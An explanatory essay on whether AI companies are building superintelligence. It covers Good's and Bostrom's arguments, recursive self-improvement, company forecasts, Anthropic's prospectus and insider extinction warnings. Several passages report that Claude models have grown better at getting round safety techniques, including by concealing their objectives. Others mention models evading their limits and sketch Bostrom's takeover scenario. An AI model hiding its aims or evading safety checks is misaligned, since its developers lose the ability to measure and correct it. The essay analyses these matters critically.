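# Are AI Companies Building Superintelligence? The Credibility of the Claim and the Sociology of Those Who Believe It

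## What superintelligence means and where the idea came from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that in September 2026 two research leads at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote publicly that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone. Sceptics hold that no one knows how to build superintelligence; *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, argued that no AI design had ever shown sustained self-improvement without human help. Who is right depends partly on what the word means, and people use it for very different things.

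### The basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are all built on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to reason through problems and use tools. On its own, an LLM answers a prompt and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or editing a file, receives the result, and repeats the process until it reaches its goal or stops without reaching it. Agents matter here because nobody expects a machine to do scientific research or run a business in a single reply.

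Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work. This definition leaves much open, including price, as the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about superintelligence, pointed out. An agent that does an accountant's job perfectly well for $5,000 an hour is human-level if the test is doing the work at all, but not if the test is doing it for an accountant's wage. Only a machine that passes the wage test would put accountants out of work. Conversely, cheap systems could replace most workers even if they did the job somewhat worse.

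Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster or better. Definitions of the term vary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it broadly, for an AI that edits its own files as well as one that builds a wholly new system, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2001 he applied the term to changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at some task. An LLM that speeds up the training of its successor meets the broad definition, but it meets Yudkowsky's only if the successor is also better at improving AI. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether a company announcing the start of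 recursive self-improvement is describing something modest or enormous.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been Alan Turing's assistant. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, used the word "ultraintelligent" for a machine able to outdo by far "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes only a few lines:

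1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

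Good left the fourth step implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. In the fifth, he said the machine would be the last necessary invention, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, kept that condition when he quoted the passage in his essay on the "singularity", but others drop it. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) puts a full stop where the condition should begin, which makes Good's claim appear unconditional.

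The third step of the argument is stronger than it looks, because if designers of merely human ability can build the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer ought to get further. This isn't proof, since the first machine might already be close to some limit. The fourth step also requires each improvement to be big enough, and to come quickly enough, to lead to the next. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies this as the key issue and calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) explains that François Chollet, an AI researcher and a critic of the idea, expects those returns to diminish or other constraints to bind. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed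 25 researchers about the scenario and gave them a definition in which every round is faster and better than the one before and the process eventually needs no humans. Good's premises don't establish that this would happen, because a series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy his third and fourth steps without causing an explosion.

The argument also doesn't show that anyone can build the first machine. Good sketched a separate argument for that. Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could probably go from there to a human baby at many times the expense, and then to a baby Newton or better with only "a further small percentage increase in cost". He was assuming that ordinary people and geniuses are close together on a scale that also includes lizards, so a project that could reach the first would need little more to reach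 the second. The idea is suggestive, but Good had no way to estimate the cost of any stage. His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of an LLM, but he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

### Bostrom's definition

Most people in the field now use the definition that Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave in *Superintelligence* (2014): any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It resembles Good's definition, with two small but important differences. "Virtually all" allows a few gaps that Good's "all" does not, and "any intellect" is not limited to AI. Bostrom also discussed other routes to superintelligence, including emulating a human brain in software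 and biologically enhancing people.

The definitions also differ in what follows from them. Good's machine is a superb designer of machines by definition, because designing machines is one of the things people do. Bostrom's could in principle have its gap exactly there. Whether a superintelligence would set off an explosion therefore becomes a separate hypothesis, and Bostrom offered a simple model for thinking about it:

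dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimisation power applied to it (the amount of effort spent improving it, weighted by quality), and R is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. If a fixed team of humans supplies O and R stays constant, intelligence rises at a steady rate. If the system does its own research, so that O grows in proportion to I, and R still stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if R also grows in proportion to I, because the easy discoveries come first, the two effects cancel and growth is steady again. If R grows faster than I, progress slows even though the system keeps getting smarter.

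The model's conclusions depend on how R behaves, which no definition can settle. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that restates Bostrom's case as numbered propositions, rightly concentrates on this point. In that reconstruction, low recalcitrance leads to an intelligence explosion, the explosion gives one system a decisive advantage over everyone else, and this is dangerous because the system's goals probably differ from ours. The argument therefore depends on recalcitrance being low.

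### One field, most fields, all fields

Much of the confusion about superintelligence comes from failing to distinguish superhuman skill in a single field, superhuman skill in most fields with some gaps, and superhuman skill in every field.

Free chess software has long played better than any world champion, but it can't do anything else. Nobody calls it superintelligent, however much better than people it becomes at chess.

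A 2026 model might prove theorems that specialists could not prove but fail at some tasks that a competent office worker handles every day. Such a model is superhuman in at least part of mathematics but plainly not in every field. Whether it is superhuman in most fields depends on how one counts them. Someone who divides mathematics into forty specialities and puts all office work under one heading will get a different answer from someone who does the reverse, and Bostrom's "virtually all" includes no rule for counting. What the model fails at probably matters more than how often it fails. Failing to notice its own mistakes over a month-long project limits a model's power to change the world much more than failing to judge whether a joke is funny.

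The same model shows that Good's argument assumes more than it needs. Good defined his machine as better than everyone at everything, but the later steps depend only on its skill at designing machines. A system with serious gaps elsewhere could still start the process he described if it were good enough at AI research. A system could also conceivably outclass people in law, medicine and mathematics but never start the process, because it lacks whatever AI research turns out to require.

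The last case contains no AI. An aircraft manufacturer with ten thousand engineers can design an airliner, which no individual could do in a lifetime. Compared with one person, the company is superhuman in many fields, but not in all of them, because adding people doesn't help with everything. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Bostrom allowed for "collective superintelligence", a system made up of many lesser minds, but required it to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system. Those systems include existing companies, so they cannot qualify.

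The company also shows that "more capable than humans" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the humans are individuals or groups. A machine that beats every individual might still lose to a large laboratory or a government, and organised groups are the relevant comparison if the worry is that a machine could overpower humanity. AIs can also work in groups. Ten thousand copies of an AGI, each no better than a good professional, would together amount to something like the aircraft manufacturer, but working at computer speed and without breaks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly replaces the picture of one AI rewriting itself with a population of AIs that collectively design the next generation.

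### From mathematicians to company founders

Before Good, Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's own idea to a 1959 paper. The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanisław Ulam mentioned the ever faster progress of technology in general, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes this remark and also reports an objection from Bertram Bowden, a pioneer of British computing, that there is no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man when it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method".

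For decades, mostly futurists discussed the idea. Vinge popularized it in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did so again in popular books, crediting Good. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to work on the problem, and Bostrom gave the idea academic standing. *Data Science at the Singularity* calls Good's wording "charismatic and compelling" and says it is easy to see why Kurzweil seized on it. That description is fair, because the passage is short, quotable and reads like a proof.

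The idea reached the companies fairly directly, often through personal acquaintance. Shane Legg titled his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. Two years later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general intelligence. That same year Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, and through it met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. That summer Elon Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman also recommended the book, writing on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December, Musk, Altman and several others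 founded OpenAI.

The founders of both companies took the prospect of superintelligence seriously before 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind today's LLMs. So they can't have inferred it from the performance of LLMs, even though LLMs now seem to support it. It's also hard to argue that they made it up to sell LLMs, because they didn't have any yet.

### A word in general use

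By late 2026 the word had spread well beyond this circle and lost much of its meaning. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports and websites. A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president's new name already had a different technical meaning. The order did not change the legal definition of AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it applies the new name to whatever the existing statute counts as AI, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. An email spam filter fits that definition. The law firm Wiley noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the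 president's science adviser must still propose a new statutory definition, so the legal meaning may change.

Other politicians kept the older sense. Six days before the order, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described a bill that treated superintelligence and advanced AI as different things, banning the first but only pausing development of the second. California's governor told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the high standard the term implies.

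When a government or company calls a system "superintelligence", the label is not evidence about the system. Even within Meta, leaders have used the word very differently. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on an earnings call in the autumn of 2026, as Musk did on his own call, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used the word to warn about machines a thousand times smarter than humans in every field, and doubted that people could keep control of them.

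## What the companies claim: four different claims

Because the term "superintelligence" is so vague, it matters what exactly a company claims about it. A company that talks about building superintelligence may mean that it is trying to, that it knows how, that superintelligence will arrive by about a certain date, or that it already has superintelligence or the beginnings of it. These are different claims, not one claim made with more or less confidence. A company can try without knowing how, or know how without any idea of how long the work will take. It can also be right about the date even if a competitor builds superintelligence first.

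| Claim | What would make it true | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We aim to build it | The company directs its money and staff towards superintelligence | Budgets, and plans that would be pointless without that aim |
| We know a path to it | Following the stated method would produce it | A mechanism, described in enough detail for others to find the weak step |
| It will arrive by about a certain date | It arrives by then | A forecast that names an event and a date, and preferably a probability |
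| We have it, or its beginnings | A present system meets the definition, or is an early stage of a process that leads there | A demonstration that outsiders can check |

### The aim

Most of the companies state their aim openly. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the blog post "Reflections" that the company was starting to look past AGI to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", as TIME reported. That June he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named after the only product it intends to build.

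Other companies use "superintelligence" to mean something different. In July 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence", which would help each user pursue their own goals. In November 2025 Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. He said its goals included systems that surpass doctors at diagnosis. A system that did only that would be superhuman in one field, like a chess program. Google DeepMind mostly talks about AGI.

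Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence that it expects high demand than that it is trying to build superintelligence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that by early November the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a company that expected only to sell an enormous amount of ordinary AI would also need data centres.

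In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He also concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. This supports the claim about aims much better than spending on computers does, but it isn't evidence of whether the plan will work.

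### The path

In "Reflections", Altman was confident that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The sentence is about AGI and doesn't specify which traditional understanding he meant. By June he was claiming more, writing that most of the path was "now lit" and that the least likely part of the work was already done. He didn't describe the path in detail, but he had given the general idea in an earlier essay. Deep learning "got predictably better with scale", he wrote, so developers gave it more resources. In *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on that essay, Lockwood took this to mean that the best models will keep needing bigger and more expensive supercomputers.

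Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says more about the mechanism. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He then describes a feedback loop, in which AI that already writes much of Anthropic's code speeds up work on the next model, which will speed up the work further. The obvious objection is that this finding covers only measurable skills, and AI research may depend on a kind of judgement that nobody knows how to measure well.

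Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, addresses this objection. It divides building a model into engineering and research, and argues that Claude has become very good at carrying out both but still lags at choosing what to work on. The evidence that Claude can carry out the work is strong. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a standard test of rewriting a small AI training program to run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

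The evidence on judgement is thinner. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the session up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the researcher was known to have chosen poorly in all of these cases. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, a figure Favaro and Clark give in a footnote. The test therefore shows that models are getting better at spotting a bad turn, but that they still lose easily to researchers who are choosing well.

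They also argue that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. They conclude that AI development should get much faster even if Claude never acquires good research judgement.

How much faster depends on a rule that they bring up themselves, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

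1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work and does it eight times faster, the whole process goes about 4.7 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would be only ten times faster, because people would still take as long to do the last tenth. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since people cannot review code as fast as Claude now writes it. A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but Good's explosion has no such limit. To go beyond tenfold, AI must take over the choosing as well. Favaro and Clark say it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce that ability.

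They sketch three futures and think Anthropic is probably heading into the one in which AI does most of the work while people still set the direction. They consider full recursive self-improvement plausible and a stall unlikely. They describe a real mechanism and identify the one part that is missing. Altman may have an equally good account of his "lit" path, but he doesn't give it in the essay.

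### The date

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be possible "in a few thousand days (!)". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is June 2038. Because he said only that it might be possible, he would not be wrong even if it had not arrived by the end of 2038. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said superintelligence was "in sight", but gave no timeframe.

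*The Gentle Singularity* has firmer dates but vaguer events. Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The forecast includes no test for a novel insight, so two people could disagree about whether a mathematical result in 2026 was one or just a clever recombination of old insights.

Amodei did the opposite. He defined the event with care and left the date loose. He avoids the word "superintelligence" and writes about "powerful AI", which he defines as a model with these properties:

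- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can do anything a person can do remotely by computer, and do it better than the best people.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

One copy might fall short of superintelligence, because "most relevant fields" leaves room for gaps. Millions of copies working together would be hard to exclude under any definition that allows groups. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off. He gave "a decent chance" to the shorter period and "a very strong chance" to the next few years. He also wrote that if the exponential trend continues, which he said is not certain, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

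Clark's forecast is the easiest to score because it has an event, a deadline and a probability. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). People may disagree about what counts as "fully". The event also falls short of superintelligence, since a model could train a successor hardly better than itself. Four months earlier, Amodei had written that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. The two statements are compatible because "may be only" commits Amodei to very little, but someone who read only his essay would expect the event sooner.

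OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast, and managers often set goals that they expect to miss. In October 2025 Altman announced an internal goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to reach it. Google DeepMind's safety researchers were more guarded, calling it "plausible" in April 2025 that by 2030 developers would build AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

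### What they say they already have

No executive claims in these statements to have built superintelligence. In January 2025, rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly made the breakthrough, partly because fans read hints into its employees' posts about new reasoning models. Altman told the fans that the company had not built AGI and that they should lower their expectations.

Companies often claim to have the beginnings of superintelligence, though. *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", although its next sentence puts superintelligence in the future. Altman also writes that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. People also rely on the electricity grid every day, so this sense of "powerful" has little to do with intelligence.

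Altman's more serious claim is that AI tools which help people do AI research are "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He adds that this isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. The metaphor still implies that the process will mature, as a larva normally does, and sceptics doubt exactly that. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, which is also a loop in which a tool helps to improve itself. It has made computers vastly better without removing the need for engineers.

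The definition matters more for recursive self-improvement than for the other claims. In May 2026 Anthropic reported "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research, which Axios described as recursive self-improvement. A month later Favaro and Clark used the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote "We are not there yet." The early signs count as the beginnings of recursive self-improvement in the looser sense, but only as a trend that might lead to it in the stricter one.

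By July 2026 Altman was saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). The remark suggests that the matter seems fairly settled to him, but it isn't evidence of what any system can do.

### One company, several audiences

At a business conference in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". A few weeks later he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "here for the glorious future". TIME noticed the difference in tone. The statements are consistent if AGI is a modest milestone and superintelligence brings the upheaval, and Altman said in December that there would be a long continuation between the two. But the conference audience heard mainly the reassuring part.

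On 1 June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and announced the submission (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later it published Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that they expected Anthropic to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They added that one company pausing alone would accomplish much less. Fortune (2026) overstated their position when it remarked that a company worth almost $1 trillion was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public.

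Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as again making clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. So Anthropic gave the public and investors the same policy, which is to carry on unless the others stop too, but different reasons to care about self-improvement. In June it said the world needed more time to prepare for self-improvement, and in October it said the business must not miss it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes a December 2025 post in which OpenAI also warned that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

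The tone on extinction differs even more. According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

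### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus became public on 26 October 2026 as part of a Form S-1, which companies must file with the SEC before first selling stock to the public in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

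On self-improvement, Anthropic's filing is plain about the present and hedged about what might follow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as stating that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, "could undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, picks out two more warnings. A flaw in today's Claude could pass into the next version and compound across versions, and Anthropic might not notice that its own development had sharply accelerated until afterwards.

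The passages on catastrophe follow the same pattern. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It reports as fact that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and adds that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It doubts that any insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

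The promises are hedged too. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic states outright that it has started to make biological discoveries with Claude. But Anthropic qualifies the usefulness of one discovery three times, writing that a molecular machine "might have the potential to be developed into" a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Anthropic also writes that it believes AI will profoundly accelerate medical progress, "potentially" curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

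Some readers inferred a much bolder claim. *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) responds to a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic bet that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. Gruber argues that the offering makes sense only if Anthropic alone is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence", and compares this to waiting for the rapture. But the bet Reuters described is about AI in general. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had also grown from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, so an investor could buy the shares, wisely or not, without believing in superintelligence.

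### What legal liability adds

Before the filing appeared, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had helped set its products apart. It argued that a document officers and directors must sign would be different. This is partly right, but signing pushes a company in two directions.

The cover of Anthropic's *S-1* carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The main threat to a company that makes false claims in a prospectus is a lawsuit from investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can recover losses from the company if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. So if Claude were not doing a growing share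 of Anthropic's research, writing that it was would be a very expensive mistake. Putting "we believe" in front of a claim gives only partial protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't sincerely hold, or for leaving out facts that undercut the basis of the opinion.

Under the same section, shareholders also have a case if Anthropic leaves out a material risk that comes true, but nobody sues over a disclosed risk that never does. Courts are also more forgiving of optimistic forecasts when specific warnings accompany them. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages deals with risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies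 going public commonly disclose a long and varied list of them. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied such disclosures with a risk factor that offered no guarantee that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks an event is, because "could" can describe a chance of one in ten thousand or one in four. It is still some evidence, since software companies don't normally tell investors that their product might end humanity. The unhedged statements about what Claude currently does deserve more weight, because Anthropic would be accountable for them if they were false.

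### A threshold met on expectation

The most striking statement came in the amendments to Anthropic's S-1. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had decided the threshold was met. Anthropic explained that it had reached this decision by considering its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not by observing such an effect in its current ones. Between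 the two statements, the independent evaluator METR published its own estimate of the acceleration.

The law may partly explain the change of wording. US courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, as a federal appeals court did in 2021 in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Once Anthropic had made its determination, it would have been legally risky to keep telling investors "may imminently meet".

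Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical report on the model, is dated the day before the amendment. In it, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two documents can both be correct, since the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment is about where Anthropic's research as a whole is heading. Still, "We have met this threshold" sounds like a report of something Anthropic already has, when its stated basis is largely a forecast. Acting on a forecast is sensible for a safety policy, because a company that waits to observe a sharp acceleration may find out too late, a risk Anthropic describes in the prospectus. But the determination is weaker evidence of what Claude can do today than its wording suggests.

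A doubling would not be an intelligence explosion either. In Bostrom's model, a one-off doubling of effort makes progress faster but still steady, and that alone could meet Anthropic's threshold.

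## What people inside the companies believe, and how outsiders differ

Companies write public statements with lawyers, customers and investors in mind, so the statements may not reflect what their staff believe. In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers gave their own views.

### The September statements

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was narrower than this sounds. Coxon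 thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

Two colleagues publicly agreed with him within a day. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon with his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

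These statements about danger imply less about superintelligence than they seem to. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years must also see at least a 10% chance of AI powerful enough to do it. But the same person might put the chance of such AI at 15% or at 95%, so Hubinger's number is only a minimum. He also said "we", speaking for his colleagues, but cited no poll of them.

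Marks gave no figures for the remark about seniority. It would matter a lot if it were true, because senior staff see more of a company's unreleased work. But they also tend to own more shares, and many of them probably joined when few nonbelievers would have.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe, contrary to the usual suspicion that they exaggerate. Axios' reporters offer some support, having talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked", although they also called the warnings impossible to validate.

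### Warnings as advertising

Coxon insisted his post was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out civilization.

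Other critics are harsher. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour interprets the warnings as insiders claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors.

The best evidence for this view is the timing. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon posted. Anthropic's prospectus became public less than seven weeks later. Critics also suspect the companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This makes economic sense, because if safety audits cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter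 rate, while a start-up with twenty employees would have to close.

The marketing explanation, however, fits poorly with how each audience would receive the warnings. If they were meant for investors, they should have been most prominent in the prospectus, but Anthropic kept them short there. If they were meant to persuade politicians to protect the companies' market share, they went too far, because Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and went on to propose a ban on superintelligence. The public was already hostile, and telling people that the product may kill them was unlikely to help companies get planning permission for data centres. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion,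 that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors, describes Kirsten Korosec's suggestion that AI companies may be showing off without meaning to. Each time they disclose that a model has got around its limits, they also tell investors how capable it is, and in the current market danger may even raise a company's value. Her colleague Sean O'Kane objected that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity and made the companies look unable to fully control their own models.

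Serazio likewise writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". That may well be true, but it is a claim about the warnings' effect, and a warning can help sales even if everyone who gives it is sincere. The commercial incentive therefore explains why a company would let Hubinger post such things better than it explains why he would want to.

### Four states of mind

A person at an AI company who says superintelligence is near could be one of at least four types, and each should behave differently. A liar thinks it is far off. Someone indifferent to the truth says whatever works without checking whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A self-deceiver believes the claim, but only because wanting to believe it has distorted how they treat the evidence. A fully sincere believer believes it because the evidence seems to them to support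 it.

| State of mind | In private | When the belief becomes expensive | When the evidence turns against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | Drops the claim among trusted colleagues | Protects money and career | Keeps making the claim while it pays |
| Indifference | Says what suits the company present | Protects money and career | Doesn't notice |
| Self-deception | Repeats the claim | May pay the price | Avoids it or explains it away |
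| Sincere belief | Repeats the claim, doubts included | May pay the price | Becomes less confident |

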